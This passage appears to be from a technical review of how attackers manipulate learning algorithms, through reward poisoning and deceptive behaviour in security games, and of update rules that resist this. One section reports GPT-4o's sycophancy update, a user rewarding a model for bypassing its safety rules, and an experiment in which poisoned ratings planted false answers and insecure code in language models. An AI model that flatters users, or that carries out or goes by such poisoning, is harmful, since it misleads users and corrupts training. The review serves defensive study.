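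Attackers may not need to know the update rule. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attack on a series of learners that starts with no knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm, and proves that it performs nearly as well as the best attack with full knowledge. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) extends such attacks to neural-network learners, including PPO. Falsifying rewards in a small fraction of training steps made these learners settle on poor policies in several simulated control tasks. Keeping the algorithm secret is therefore weak protection against an attacker who can alter rewards.

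### When an attacker can force a policy cheaply

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether an attacker can force a learner to adopt a particular policy while the total falsification grows more slowly than the number of episodes T. The learner describes each action in each situation by a list of features and assumes that rewards are linear in those features.

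The test checks whether there are false rewards that are also linear in the features, stay within a size limit, and make the target policy better than every alternative by some margin, while the rewards for the target policy itself stay truthful. If such rewards exist, the attacker has to lie only when the learner deviates from the target, which a no-regret learner does less and less often. If they don't exist, the attacker has to keep lying at a roughly constant rate against at least some standard learners. The test runs efficiently when the numbers of situations and actions are finite.

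The features can protect a defender from falsified rewards. For example, suppose a defender can spend none, half or all of an analyst's time on the database, and it assumes that the payoff changes linearly with the time spent. The attacker wants the defender to choose half. Under the linear assumption, the estimate for half is always the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both. The defender will keep trying the extremes, however the attacker falsifies their rewards.

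However, the same attacker can easily make the defender spend no time on the database by making every extra hour look harmful. A defender should therefore run the test on each policy that would be dangerous to adopt. A learner that keeps a separate estimate for each option lacks even this partial protection, and for such learners the test gives the 0.132 threshold from the chain.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks. They trained neural networks to find features that made each task approximately linear, then attacked learners that used those features. When the test predicted that an attack would work, the attacker achieved its goal in 97% to 100% of cases. When the test predicted that an attack would fail, the attacker still succeeded in 7% to 12% of cases, depending on the task, and these are the errors that matter to a defender. The test's result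 for the same task could also change with the features the network found, so a reassuring result may not hold after retraining.

### Learners that tolerate false data

A learner can't always detect false rewards, but it can limit their effect. Researchers usually measure the attack by its corruption budget C, the total size of the changes to the rewards. They then calculate the learner's regret from the true rewards.

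Under bandit feedback, an attacker can do much more damage if it sees the learner's action before choosing its lie. Exp3 and similar rules divide each payoff by the action's probability, so a lie of 1 unit about an action with a probability of 1% shifts that action's estimated payoff by 100 units. If the attacker has to choose its lie before the learner acts, the learner usually picks another action and never sees the lie. An attacker who sees the action first can save its whole budget for the rare rounds in which a lie has the largest effect.

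Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, designed an FTRL learner for this stronger attacker. They replaced the usual estimates with ones whose sensitivity to a lie doesn't depend on how rare the action is. The learner also adds a correction that offsets the bias from the remaining lies. If payoffs depend linearly on d features and there are K actions, its regret over T rounds is at most about

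√(dT ln K) + dC,

up to constants and logarithmic factors.

With 10 features, 100 actions and a million rounds, the first term is about 6,800 units, compared with about 32,000 in the best previous bound. A corruption budget C of 1,000 units, an average of only 0.001 per round, adds 10,000 units through the second term. No algorithm can remove this term, because every learner has regret of order dC in some cases. Di and Gu's learner must also know C in advance, and a defender can only guess how much an attacker will be able to falsify. For problems where the environment moves between several situations, *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which regret grows as √T + C when the attacker corrupts those moves.

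*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates certificates, which are guaranteed upper limits on the harm from any attacker who watches the learner and adapts. In the paper's model, each data point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability, and the attacker can choose what those points contain but not when they arrive.

The simplest case is a learner that tracks an average. If 5% of its data comes from an attacker who can report values up to 10 units too high, the attacker can raise its estimate by at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units on average. A stricter limit on the reported values reduces this shift, but a smaller step size doesn't.

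For other learners, the method assigns a number λ to each learner state. It then finds the largest possible value of

(expected change in λ during the next update) + (harm in the current state).

Once the learner's behaviour has settled into a stable pattern, the changes in λ average out to zero, so the average harm can't exceed this largest value, whatever the attacker does. A computer searches for the λ that gives the lowest limit.

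Bose and colleagues computed certificates for image classifiers and for a simple model that scores how helpful a chatbot's answers are. In the image experiments, where attackers supplied 1% to 5% of the data, every simulated attack did less harm than the certified maximum. Poor choices of step size and regularization made the learner much more vulnerable. The method has so far worked only for averages and linear models, so it can't certify a typical neural-network defender.

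Certificates also exist for reinforcement learners that train once on a stored dataset. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees a minimum total reward after an attack of a given size, and can guarantee that the learner's action in a particular situation won't change. These guarantees don't cover an attacker who responds to the learner during training.

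### Pretending to be a different attacker

Some defenders learn the attacker's preferences and then choose the best defence for those preferences. In a security game where the defender commits first, it can try different guard schedules and observe which target the attacker chooses each time. An attacker that expects this can choose targets as if it had other preferences.

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two targets, A and B, and a single guard. The defender loses 1 unit from a break-in at either target. The attacker gains 3 units from a break-in at A, 1 from a break-in at B, and nothing from a failed attack.

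Against an honest attacker, the defender learns to guard A 75% of the time and B 25%. Either target is then worth 0.75 to the attacker. Ties go in favour of the defender, who commits first, so the attacker chooses A. The defender loses 0.25 on average.

Now the attacker pretends that A is also worth 1, so the defender learns to guard each target half the time. Both targets then seem equally attractive under the false preferences, so attacking A is consistent with them. The attack's true value to the attacker is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The lie doubles the attacker's payoff and doubles the defender's loss, to 0.5.

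### Why the lie leads to a maximin strategy

The attacker's false preferences make the game look zero-sum, so the defender plays its maximin strategy, the mixed strategy with the best worst-case payoff. Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, misleading the defender into playing a maximin strategy is always an optimal deception for the attacker.

The reason is that the defender can always fall back on this strategy. In the example, it can limit its loss to 0.5 without knowing anything about the attacker, so it will never adopt a schedule that it expects to do worse. Whatever lie the attacker tells, the defender must therefore spend at least half its time guarding the target it expects the attacker to choose. The attacker can then earn at most 1.5 from A or 0.5 from B. Pretending that the game is zero-sum earns the full 1.5, so no other lie can do better.

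The manipulation makes the defender's learning worthless, but the defender ends up no worse off than if it had used the maximin strategy from the start. A defender who suspects manipulation can therefore skip the learning, use the maximin strategy and accept the same loss. The result covers only the schedule the defender finally adopts, not what either side loses during the learning phase.

### Committing to a response for each report

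Gan and colleagues propose that the defender decide in advance how to respond to each set of attacker preferences it might learn. They treat the preferences suggested by the attacker's behaviour as a report, and call the defender's full list of responses a policy. The attacker knows the policy and chooses its report accordingly.

Suppose the defender knows that A is worth either 3 or 1 to the attacker. If the attacker reports 3, the defender guards A 75% of the time and B 25%, as before. If it reports 1, the defender guards A 50% of the time and B only 49%, so an attacker with the reported preferences would strictly prefer B. An attacker that values A at 3 but reports 1 must therefore attack B to match its report. This earns it only 0.51, while telling the truth earns it 0.75. Against an attacker that really values both targets equally, the defender loses 0.51 instead of 0.50.

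The adjustment has to depend on the report. If the defender also guarded B slightly less after a report of 3, the honest attacker would switch to B and the defender would lose about 0.76. The defender also has to keep checking that the attacker's behaviour matches its report, because an attacker who reported 1 and then attacked A would earn 1.5.

More possible attackers make the problem harder. The table adds an attacker who values A at 2, and shows the defender's chance of stopping the attack.

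| Attacker's true value for A | Attacker is honest | Attacker lies and the defender believes it | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | just under 50% |

Under the best policy, the defender guards A two thirds of the time whether the attacker reports 3 or 2. The defender can't do better against the first attacker, because that attacker would otherwise pretend that A is worth 2. Gan and colleagues shift the payoffs so that none is negative, then divide the defender's result against each possible attacker by its result if that attacker were honest. The lowest of these ratios is the policy's efficiency. The best policy raises efficiency from 67% (50/75) to 89% (67/75).

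Gan and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best policy when the list of possible attackers is finite. For infinite or unknown lists, they suggest a simpler rule that breaks ties randomly. When several targets are equally good for the reported attacker, the defender picks one at random, giving more weight to those that are better for the defender, and adjusts its schedule slightly so that the reported attacker would prefer that target. An honest attacker is indifferent among these targets, but a liar may have to attack one it doesn't want. In the original two-target example, this lowers the liar's payoff from 1.5 to 1, still more than the 0.75 it gets by being honest.

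In randomly generated games, the defender lost little by believing the attacker. The loss became large when Gan and colleagues always included a possible attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because the other attackers could then imitate it. The best policy recovered most of this loss, and the randomized rule usually did somewhat worse. A defender who can rule out a zero-sum attacker may therefore lose little to imitation, but in security a zero-sum attacker is often the most plausible kind.

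### Lying over several steps

An attacker that maintains a false identity may lose something each time the defender tests it. In the two-target example, only some schedules reveal whether A is worth 3 or 1 to the attacker. If the defender guards A between 50% and 75% of the time and B for the rest, an attacker that values A at 3 prefers to attack A, while one that values it at 1 prefers B. An attacker that values A at 3 but pretends to value it at 1 must therefore attack B on these days, losing up to 1 unit a day. Once the defender believes the lie, the attacker gains 0.75 units a day, so it recovers the loss from ten tests, at most 10 units, within 14 days.

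A defender that keeps testing can make the lie unprofitable only if it runs the most revealing tests on more than three days in seven. On those days, it guards A barely half the time and loses about 0.5 units even to an honest attacker. Its average loss would rise from 0.25 to about 0.36. The policy with a separate response for each report deters the same lie without this added loss.

The attacker may also not know which of its attacks end up in the defender's data, so to be safe it has to act out the false preferences on every test day. If the defender records only one attack in three, ten recorded tests take about 30 days, and lying loses the attacker up to 30 units instead of 10. An attacker that knew which attacks were recorded could behave honestly on the other 20 days. Incomplete records can therefore deter an attacker with a short horizon, but one that expects to exploit the defender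 for more than 40 days still profits.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Many deployed systems learn from their users, and some users have reasons to mislead them. However, few deliberate attacks on such systems have been publicly documented, and the best-known cases don't involve an attacker planning against a known update rule.

Zhang and colleagues cite Tay, a Twitter chatbot that a group of users deliberately taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release in 2016. They don't describe how Tay learned, so the case shows that users will try to corrupt a chatbot, but not how much knowing its update rule would help an attacker.

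Language models now learn from ratings on a much larger scale. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a version of its chatbot on heart reactions, which users give to about 0.1% of its messages. Meta trained one model to predict which responses would receive a heart, then trained the chatbot to score well on that prediction as well as on helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them.

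Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial". They kept adversarial examples in the training data and relied on the separate safety score to limit the damage. They report no organized attack, but feedback can distort a model even when users are sincere. Training the chatbot too hard to earn hearts taught it to end messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

OpenAI had a more visible failure of this kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main signal, which had limited this behaviour. Nobody planned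 this outcome, but it shows that user ratings can noticeably change a widely used model and that testing before release can miss the change.

Some users reward harmful behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) shows a case from real chat logs in which a user responded positively after getting a model to bypass its safety rules. A single conversation like this doesn't reveal whether the user was trying to influence later training.

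The most direct evidence that a user could corrupt a model through the feedback it learns from is a laboratory experiment. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who could only write prompts and rate the responses. They trained open models with about seven billion parameters on 2,000 rated examples, 10% of them from the attacker. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model chose the false answer 65% of the time, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would probably have missed the attack.

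The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them from the attacker, it went back to its original answers about the invented animal and about false financial news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The attack worked better on code. With the original 10% share, 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended tasks contained an insecure setting. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new claim.

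A single user of a popular chatbot would supply far less than 10% of the ratings. But in the multiple-choice tests on false news, the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share. The model chose the false answer 73% of the time after training on 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, compared with 34% without any. Commercial systems may filter out such ratings, and Hillel and colleagues could not test those filters. Their attacker also prepared all its feedback before training began, so the experiments don't show how much more an attacker could achieve by watching the model change and adjusting its ratings.

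## Choosing an update rule that limits the gain

A no-regret learner with a well-tuned step size already limits what an attacker can gain in a zero-sum matrix game, but it may not do so in a general-sum game where the defender has three or more actions. The first alternative to consider there is a rule that keeps swap regret low.

### The Blum–Mansour construction

In 2007, Blum and Mansour showed how to build a learner with low swap regret out of ordinary no-regret learners. In the version that Hartline presents, a learner with k actions runs k sub-learners, one for each action. All of them can use multiplicative weights, but each keeps its own totals. A round has four steps:

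1. Each sub-learner a recommends a mixed strategy. Write M(a, b) for the probability it gives to action b.
2. The learner finds a mix p that satisfies p(b) = Σ p(a) M(a, b) for every action b, where the sum runs over all sub-learners a.
3. It draws its action from p.
4. It multiplies the round's payoffs by p(a) and passes the result to sub-learner a.

The mix p in step 2 is a stationary distribution of a random process that moves between actions. From action a, the next action is drawn from sub-learner a's recommendation. If the first action is drawn from p, the next one also has distribution p. At least one such mix always exists.

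Suppose that, in the game with a database worth 3 units and a web server worth 1, the database sub-learner recommends guarding the database 90% of the time and the web sub-learner recommends guarding it 30% of the time. A no-regret learner with two actions doesn't need the construction, but the arithmetic is short. The stationary mix guards the database 75% of the time, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. If the attacker then hits the database, the payoff is 0 for guarding it and −3 for guarding the web server. The database sub-learner receives these payoffs multiplied by 0.75, or 0 and −2.25, and the web sub-learner receives them multiplied by 0.25, or 0 and −0.75.

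Step 2 makes the probability of following sub-learner a equal to the probability of playing action a. Sub-learner a therefore learns from each round in proportion to how likely the learner was to play a. If its total regret is at most R, then for any substitute action b,

Σ p(a) × (payoff of a's recommended mix) ≥ Σ p(a) × (payoff of b) − R,

where the sums run over all rounds. Now add up these inequalities for all k sub-learners. By step 2, the left sides add up to the learner's own expected payoff. The right sides add up to what it would have earned by replacing each action with its substitute, minus kR. The swap regret is therefore at most kR.

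With 10 actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, multiplicative weights guarantees an average regret of at most 0.03, so by this argument the average swap regret is at most 0.30. Using sub-learners that don't need to know the number of rounds in advance improves this bound to 2h√(k ln k / T), or about 0.10. Reaching a given level of swap regret then takes k times as many rounds as the same level of ordinary regret.

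The learner needs only its own payoffs, not the attacker's actions or goals, and there is a version for bandit feedback. In the game with Top and Bottom, the manipulation fails because Right has a separate sub-learner.

A learner is non-manipulable if no attacker can earn more per round than the Stackelberg value in the long run. Low swap regret is enough to guarantee this in every matrix game, whatever the attacker's payoffs. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) explain in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that it is also necessary for that guarantee.

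### Slow guarantees and slow learners

The guarantee can take a long time to have any effect. In Hartline's game from the earlier section, the attacker earns 1 when it plays Up against Left, and the learner gains only 0.01 by switching to Right. Suppose other attacks in the same game can reduce the learner's payoff by up to 1, so it has to tune its step size to that range. To hold the attacker to 0.05 per round above the Stackelberg value, the learner needs an average swap regret of at most 0.0005. With two actions, the bound guarantees this only after 22 million rounds, which take three and a half years at one decision every five seconds.

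The learner may do better than its bound, and a designer can also speed up the protection by changing the scores. If the learner's gain from switching to Right were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the same bound would take about 220,000 rounds, or 13 days. The designer can raise the gain by overstating the loss from attacks that the attacker values highly, but the defender then optimizes a score that isn't quite its real loss.

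The construction also makes the learner slower, because each sub-learner receives only a share of every payoff (5% with 20 actions played equally often). In *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2024) found that this slowness can outweigh the benefit of the stronger guarantee. They had multiplicative-weights learners play against Blum–Mansour learners for 1,000 rounds, first with the same nominal learning rate and then with a higher rate for the Blum–Mansour learner. The table gives average payoffs per round, with the multiplicative-weights player's payoff first.

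| Game | Same nominal rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.09, 0.12 |
| Second-price auction | 0.41, 0.01 | 0.03, 0.16 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 0.70, 0.36 | 0.53, 0.55 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.11, 0.11 |

In Battle of the Sexes, both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. Although both players had the same nominal rate, the multiplicative-weights player settled on its favourite action first, and the slower player had to adapt. In the second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, two multiplicative-weights players earned only 0.02 each. When one switched to the Blum–Mansour rule, the other's payoff rose to 0.41.

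The adjustment makes each sub-learner react k times as strongly to a payoff. This nearly equalized the players in Battle of the Sexes, which has two actions. In the auctions, which had about 20 possible bids, it overcorrected and made the Blum–Mansour learner faster. Xu and colleagues also searched random games for cases where the choice of rule still mattered after the adjustment. They found no differences above 0.1 in games with two to five actions per player. They found a few in games with seven, and each rule did better in some of them.

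None of the opponents planned ahead, so these results don't contradict the theorem about manipulation. They do show that a designer who switches to the Blum–Mansour rule shouldn't copy the old step size. It is safer to measure how quickly the whole learner reacts to a change and choose the step size based on that.

### Games with private information or several moves

A defender often chooses a plan that covers several situations. Suppose it receives one alert per round, either by day or by night, and blocks half of each kind. It could do this by mixing "always block" with "never block", or by mixing "block only by day" with "block only by night". Its behaviour is the same either way, but replacing "always block" with another plan changes only the first mix. Swap regret is therefore ambiguous in such games.

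The same problem arises in Bayesian games, where players have private information, and in sequential games such as poker. Researchers have proposed many definitions of swap regret for these games. The strongest ones prevent manipulation but are probably too hard to minimize, and it was unclear whether the easier ones prevent it.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues propose profile swap regret as a solution. Its calculation starts from a record of how often each combination of the two players' choices occurred. One splits this record into groups, each with a fixed mix of choices for the learner and a fixed mix for the attacker, and adds up how much the learner would have gained by best responding in every group. Profile swap regret is the lowest total over all possible splits.

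In a matrix game, profile swap regret is the same as ordinary swap regret. Suppose the learner plays Left against Top in half the rounds and Right against Bottom in the other half. The only way to split the record is into those two halves. No other action would have improved the learner's payoff in the first half, but playing Mid would have gained it 1 unit per round in the second, so its average profile swap regret is 0.5.

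Keeping profile swap regret low is necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation in these larger games. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give an efficient rule that limits the attacker's total gain above the Stackelberg value to the order of √(dT), where d is the dimension of the game. But they prove that calculating profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard, even in Bayesian games. A company can therefore run a rule with this guarantee, but may be unable to calculate the profile swap regret of another vendor's defender from its logs.

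*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler rule. The learner tracks the gap between the actual record of play and an ideal record in which it always best responded. Each round, it solves a small zero-sum game to find a strategy that keeps this gap from growing in its current direction, whatever the attacker does. The total gap over T rounds then grows only with √T.

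The new rule also limits linear swap regret, which considers only substitutions that are linear in the learner's strategy. The bound is of order d√T, where d is now the dimension of the learner's strategy set, and no rule can do better in general. The only earlier efficient method had a bound of order d⁴√T or worse, which is at least a thousand times larger when d = 10, ignoring constants. The new rule first has to rescale the strategy set, and Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this one-time step may be slow.

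Profile swap regret is the right measure for a learner that sees the attacker's strategy after each round, but a learner that sees only what its own plans would have earned needs a stronger property, polytope swap regret, to be safe from manipulation. All of these results are for one attacker and one learner.

### Two safe learners can be manipulated together

Large networks often have several defending programs. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that giving each one low swap regret doesn't protect the group. In its example, an attacker and two learners each choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 if it matches the attacker, and the attacker earns 1 if the learners disagree. Both learners use the Blum–Mansour rule with a step size of 1/√T. They always have the same probabilities of choosing 0 and 1, but each draws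 its action independently.

If the learners each play 1 with probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. An attacker who alternates between 0 and 1 keeps both learners close to an even mix and earns almost 0.5 per round. An attacker who flips a fair coin each round does worse, because chance produces more of one action than the other and the learners drift together towards that action. They drift further if the coin is biased.

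Collina and colleagues prove that alternation beats every fixed mix by at least about 0.00001 per round, however long the game lasts. Their bound is very loose. Calculating the learners' drift from the update formula gives an advantage of about 0.015 per round over flipping a fair coin. Over 10,000 rounds, the attacker earns about 5,000 units by alternating and 4,850 by flipping the coin.

This result uses a different definition of manipulation, in which a group of learners is safe if the attacker gains nothing by changing its strategy over time. The attacker in the example doesn't beat its Stackelberg value. That value is 1 if ties go in its favour, because both learners are indifferent when the attacker mixes evenly and could then choose opposite actions. The definition also doesn't require the learners to do well, so a group of frozen defenders satisfies it even if they all play badly.

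Collina and colleagues construct rules that keep each learner's swap regret low and also make the group safe. The learners have to know one another's payoffs, though not the attacker's, and compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. No efficient rule can avoid this computation in general unless there is an efficient way to find Nash equilibria in all games, which most computer scientists doubt.

The hardness applies to learners that can't share secret random numbers, such as competing sellers in an online market. A company that owns all its defenders can let them share secret random numbers and act as one learner, so the two-player theory applies again. However, the combined learner has more actions to choose from (64 for three defenders with four actions each).

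### Minimax-Q for zero-sum stochastic games

If the game is zero-sum but has states that carry over between rounds, the standard choice is minimax-Q, which Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. An ordinary Q-learner averages over whatever the attacker has done. Minimax-Q instead keeps a separate estimate Q(s, d, u) for each situation s, defender action d and attacker action u. When the network moves from s to s′, the learner sets

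Q(s, d, u) := (1 − α) Q(s, d, u) + α (payoff + γ V(s′)).

V(s) is the most the learner can guarantee itself in situation s according to its estimates:

V(s) = max over mixes π of min over u of Σ π(d) Q(s, d, u).

A linear program finds the best mix π, which the learner then plays except when it explores.

In the game with the database and the web server, suppose the four estimates equal the immediate payoffs, so the learner guards the database 75% of the time. The attacker then breaks into the database while the learner is guarding the web server, and the network moves to a compromised condition with a value of −2. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the estimate for that pair of actions goes from −3 to 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × (−3 − 1.8) = −3.36. The learner now guards the database 77% of the time.

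The calculation doesn't depend on how often the attacker chooses each target. Attacking the web server for a month therefore can't draw this defender away from the database, although it would work against a defender that uses multiplicative weights. Once the estimates are accurate, the policy stops changing and the attacker can no longer influence it.

Before the learner converges, the attacker still has some influence. Convergence requires the learner to see every pair of actions repeatedly in every situation, and the attacker chooses which attacks it sees. Littman started all estimates at 1, the payoff for a goal in his test game. A defender that started this optimistically would treat an unseen attack as harmless, so an attacker could hold back its most damaging attack until the defender stopped preparing for it. Training against all known attacks before deployment reduces this risk.

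Littman tested the rule on a simple soccer game on a 4 × 5 grid. He trained two minimax-Q policies and two Q-learning policies for a million steps each, then froze them. The table shows how often each one won. The challengers were Q-learners, each trained specifically to beat the frozen policy it faced.

| Policy | Against random play | Against a hand-built player | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
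| Minimax-Q, trained against random play | 99.3% of 6,500 games | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against another minimax-Q learner | 99.3% of 7,200 games | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, trained against random play | 99.4% of 11,300 games | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, trained against another Q-learner | 99.5% of 8,600 games | 76.3% | 0% |

Minimax-Q wins more slowly than Q-learning against weak opponents (first column). All the policies won nearly every game, but in 100,000 steps the Q-learner trained against random play finished 11,300 games, while the minimax-Q policy with the same training finished 6,500. Minimax-Q does better than Q-learning against challengers (last column). In theory, it should break even with any challenger, so its results of 35.0% and 37.5% suggest that a million steps weren't enough.

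The challengers attacked frozen policies, so this test didn't measure manipulation during learning. But Littman did warn that a learner that keeps adapting is open to "a devious form of trickery", in which the opponent teaches it a poor policy and then exploits it. He suggested finding such an opponent for his Q-learner as future work. The planned attacks that Arslantas and colleagues described thirty years later work in much the same way.

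Minimax-Q requires the defender to observe the attacker's action in every round, which many network defenders can't do. It doesn't require knowing the attacker's payoffs. In a general-sum game, it still aims for the lowest loss the defender can guarantee, but the defender may put effort into stopping harmful attacks that no attacker has a reason to make.

### Rules that punish deviation

Another approach is to design a rule that the other side has no reason to abandon. Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024) measure this in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* with the rationality ratio, which compares the most a player can earn by deviating from a rule with what that player earns if both sides follow it. A ratio of 1 means that a player gains nothing by deviating.

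The rationality ratio has no upper limit under fictitious play or under regret matching, which plays actions in proportion to how much the learner regrets not having played them. Bajaj and colleagues prove this for fictitious play with a game in which both sides settle on an outcome that pays one of them 10. If that player always plays a different action, the other player's response raises the payoff to 10(c + 1), for any number c the game's designer chooses. This deviation is a fixed strategy, so it earns no more than the Stackelberg value. A high rationality ratio can therefore mean that the rule leads to a poor equilibrium, rather than that an opponent can gain more than the Stackelberg value by manipulating the learner.

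Two new rules add punishment to fictitious play and regret matching. Both players first try the combinations of actions in a set order to learn each other's payoffs. They then follow the original rule and check that the other player does too. If one deviates, the other switches permanently to the strategy that most limits the deviator's payoff. The rationality ratio is 1 as long as this punishment leaves the deviator no better off than following the rule.

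Bajaj and colleagues tested the first rule on the game from the section on planning, in which the first player chooses U or D and the second chooses L, B or R. When both players followed the rule, the first player earned about 8.33 per round. Against plain fictitious play, the first player could earn about 14.17 per round, or 1.7 times as much, by repeating a planned sequence. With punishment, the second player responds to such a deviation by switching to L, which limits the first player to 6 per round.

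Regret matching chooses actions randomly, so the second rule has to compare how often the other side plays each action with the expected frequency. It does this over longer and longer blocks of rounds. With the published settings, the hundredth block lasts about 127,000 rounds, and a player who deviates at the start of that block goes unpunished until it ends.

Both rules require the players to see each other's actions and payoffs. Bajaj and colleagues prove that if a player sees the other side's actions but not its payoffs, then in some games no rule can keep the ratio below any fixed limit, because the punisher may not know which of its actions would hurt the deviator. In a zero-sum game, the punisher can infer this from its own losses. A defender that sees neither the other side's actions nor its payoffs has no direct way to tell whether the other side has deviated.

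These rules suit two companies whose programs trade with each other and who both benefit from stable behaviour. They suit intrusion defence less well, because an intruder has not agreed to follow them. In a zero-sum game, the punishment for breaking them is the defender's safe mixed strategy, which it could have played from the start.

### Pareto-optimal rules

In some contract problems, both sides earn more when the learner uses a manipulable rule, so preventing manipulation isn't always best for the learner. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) therefore compares rules by what the learner earns when the attacker plays its best long-run response. One rule dominates another if, ignoring differences in average earnings that shrink to zero over time, the learner does at least as well with it against every possible attacker and better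 against at least one. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule dominates it.

An update rule's menu is the set of long-run records of play that an attacker can bring about against it. The defender chooses the rule, and the attacker then picks the record it likes best from that rule's menu. In the game with Top and Bottom, the menu of multiplicative weights includes playing Top against Left half the time and Bottom against Right the other half, but the menu of a low-swap-regret rule doesn't include this record.

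All rules with vanishing swap regret have the same menu, so in the long run an attacker has the same options against any of them. This menu is Pareto-optimal and is contained in the menu of every other no-regret rule. The usual FTRL rules, including multiplicative weights, are not Pareto-optimal in large classes of games, but the rule that dominates them often doesn't have low swap regret. A designer who replaces multiplicative weights with the Blum–Mansour rule may therefore do worse against some attackers.

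The researchers suggest designing the menu before the update rule. A designer can start with the low-swap-regret menu and add records that would benefit the learner if the attacker has the preferences the designer expects. A no-regret menu with flat sides is Pareto-optimal exactly when its worst records for the learner are the same as those in the low-swap-regret menu. Blackwell approachability, a general method, can then produce an update rule with the chosen menu.

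For most security problems, the smallest menu is the sensible default. Adding records helps only if the designer knows fairly well what the attacker wants, and an attacker with other preferences may choose an added record for reasons the designer didn't foresee. Pareto-optimality also concerns only the long run, so it doesn't limit the damage in the first months.

### Rules for one kind of game

A designer who knows the structure of the game may not need low swap regret. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) shows this for bidders facing a seller who exploits their learning. In the earlier auction example, the seller could manipulate a buyer who kept separate totals for each value of the item. Zhao's bidders instead use strategies that never bid less for a higher value, and they represent each strategy by the share of possible values for which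 it makes each bid.

Suppose a bidder bids 0 for the lowest 60% of its values, 1/2 for the next 30% and 1 for the highest 10%. Its strategy is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). After each round, the bidder calculates how its expected profit would change if it adjusted these shares, and gives the results as payoffs to any no-regret learner. Multiplicative weights works well.

Zhao proves that with this change, the seller's revenue in each round equals the revenue of an auction in which honest bidding is optimal, plus a term whose total over all rounds is limited by the learners' regret. Myerson's optimal auction earns the most of any such auction. So if all n bidders use the rule and there are K possible bids, the seller's total revenue over T rounds is at most T times the revenue of Myerson's auction, plus a term of order n√(T ln K). With three bidders, 100 bids and a million rounds, that last term is about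 0.006 per round, ignoring constant factors.

The seller can change the auction format every round, as long as a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and bidders can always avoid paying by bidding zero. Each bidder must know the distribution of its own values. The guarantee covers only the seller's revenue in single-item auctions, but the rule doesn't require sub-learners or Nash equilibria. The same update formula can be safe or open to manipulation, depending on how the learner represents its choices.

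### From matrix games to stochastic games

Most of these guarantees are for games that repeat unchanged, and they don't carry over easily to a network whose condition depends on past attacks. One approach is to treat each complete policy as a single action and each episode as a round. The three-server network from the simulations has eight conditions and four defender actions, which gives 4⁸ = 65,536 deterministic policies. A Blum–Mansour learner would need one sub-learner per policy, and its bound would guarantee average swap regret below 5% of the payoff range only after more than a billion episodes.

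An option that takes less computation is to run a separate learner for each condition of the network, each with low swap regret for the payoffs it receives. But the proof that low swap regret prevents manipulation assumes that the payoff matrix is the same in every round. Here, an action's value also depends on the network's next condition, and the value of that condition changes as the other learners update. An attacker might accept losses in one condition to influence the defender in another.

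If episodes are short, the designer can list every possible sequence of moves and treat the game as a sequential game, which profile swap regret covers. But the number of sequences grows quickly, reaching about a trillion with four actions per player and ten rounds.

Minimax-Q handles changing conditions directly, but only in zero-sum games and with a table small enough to fill. Replacing the table with a neural network removes the size limit, but Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement-learning methods have no global convergence guarantees outside the tabular case and are sensitive to how they are configured. A designer who makes this change therefore can't assume that the algorithm will converge to the safe policy.

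The last column of the table describes the evidence in the papers named above.

| Rule | Guarantee | Information needed | Main cost | Shown for deep reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
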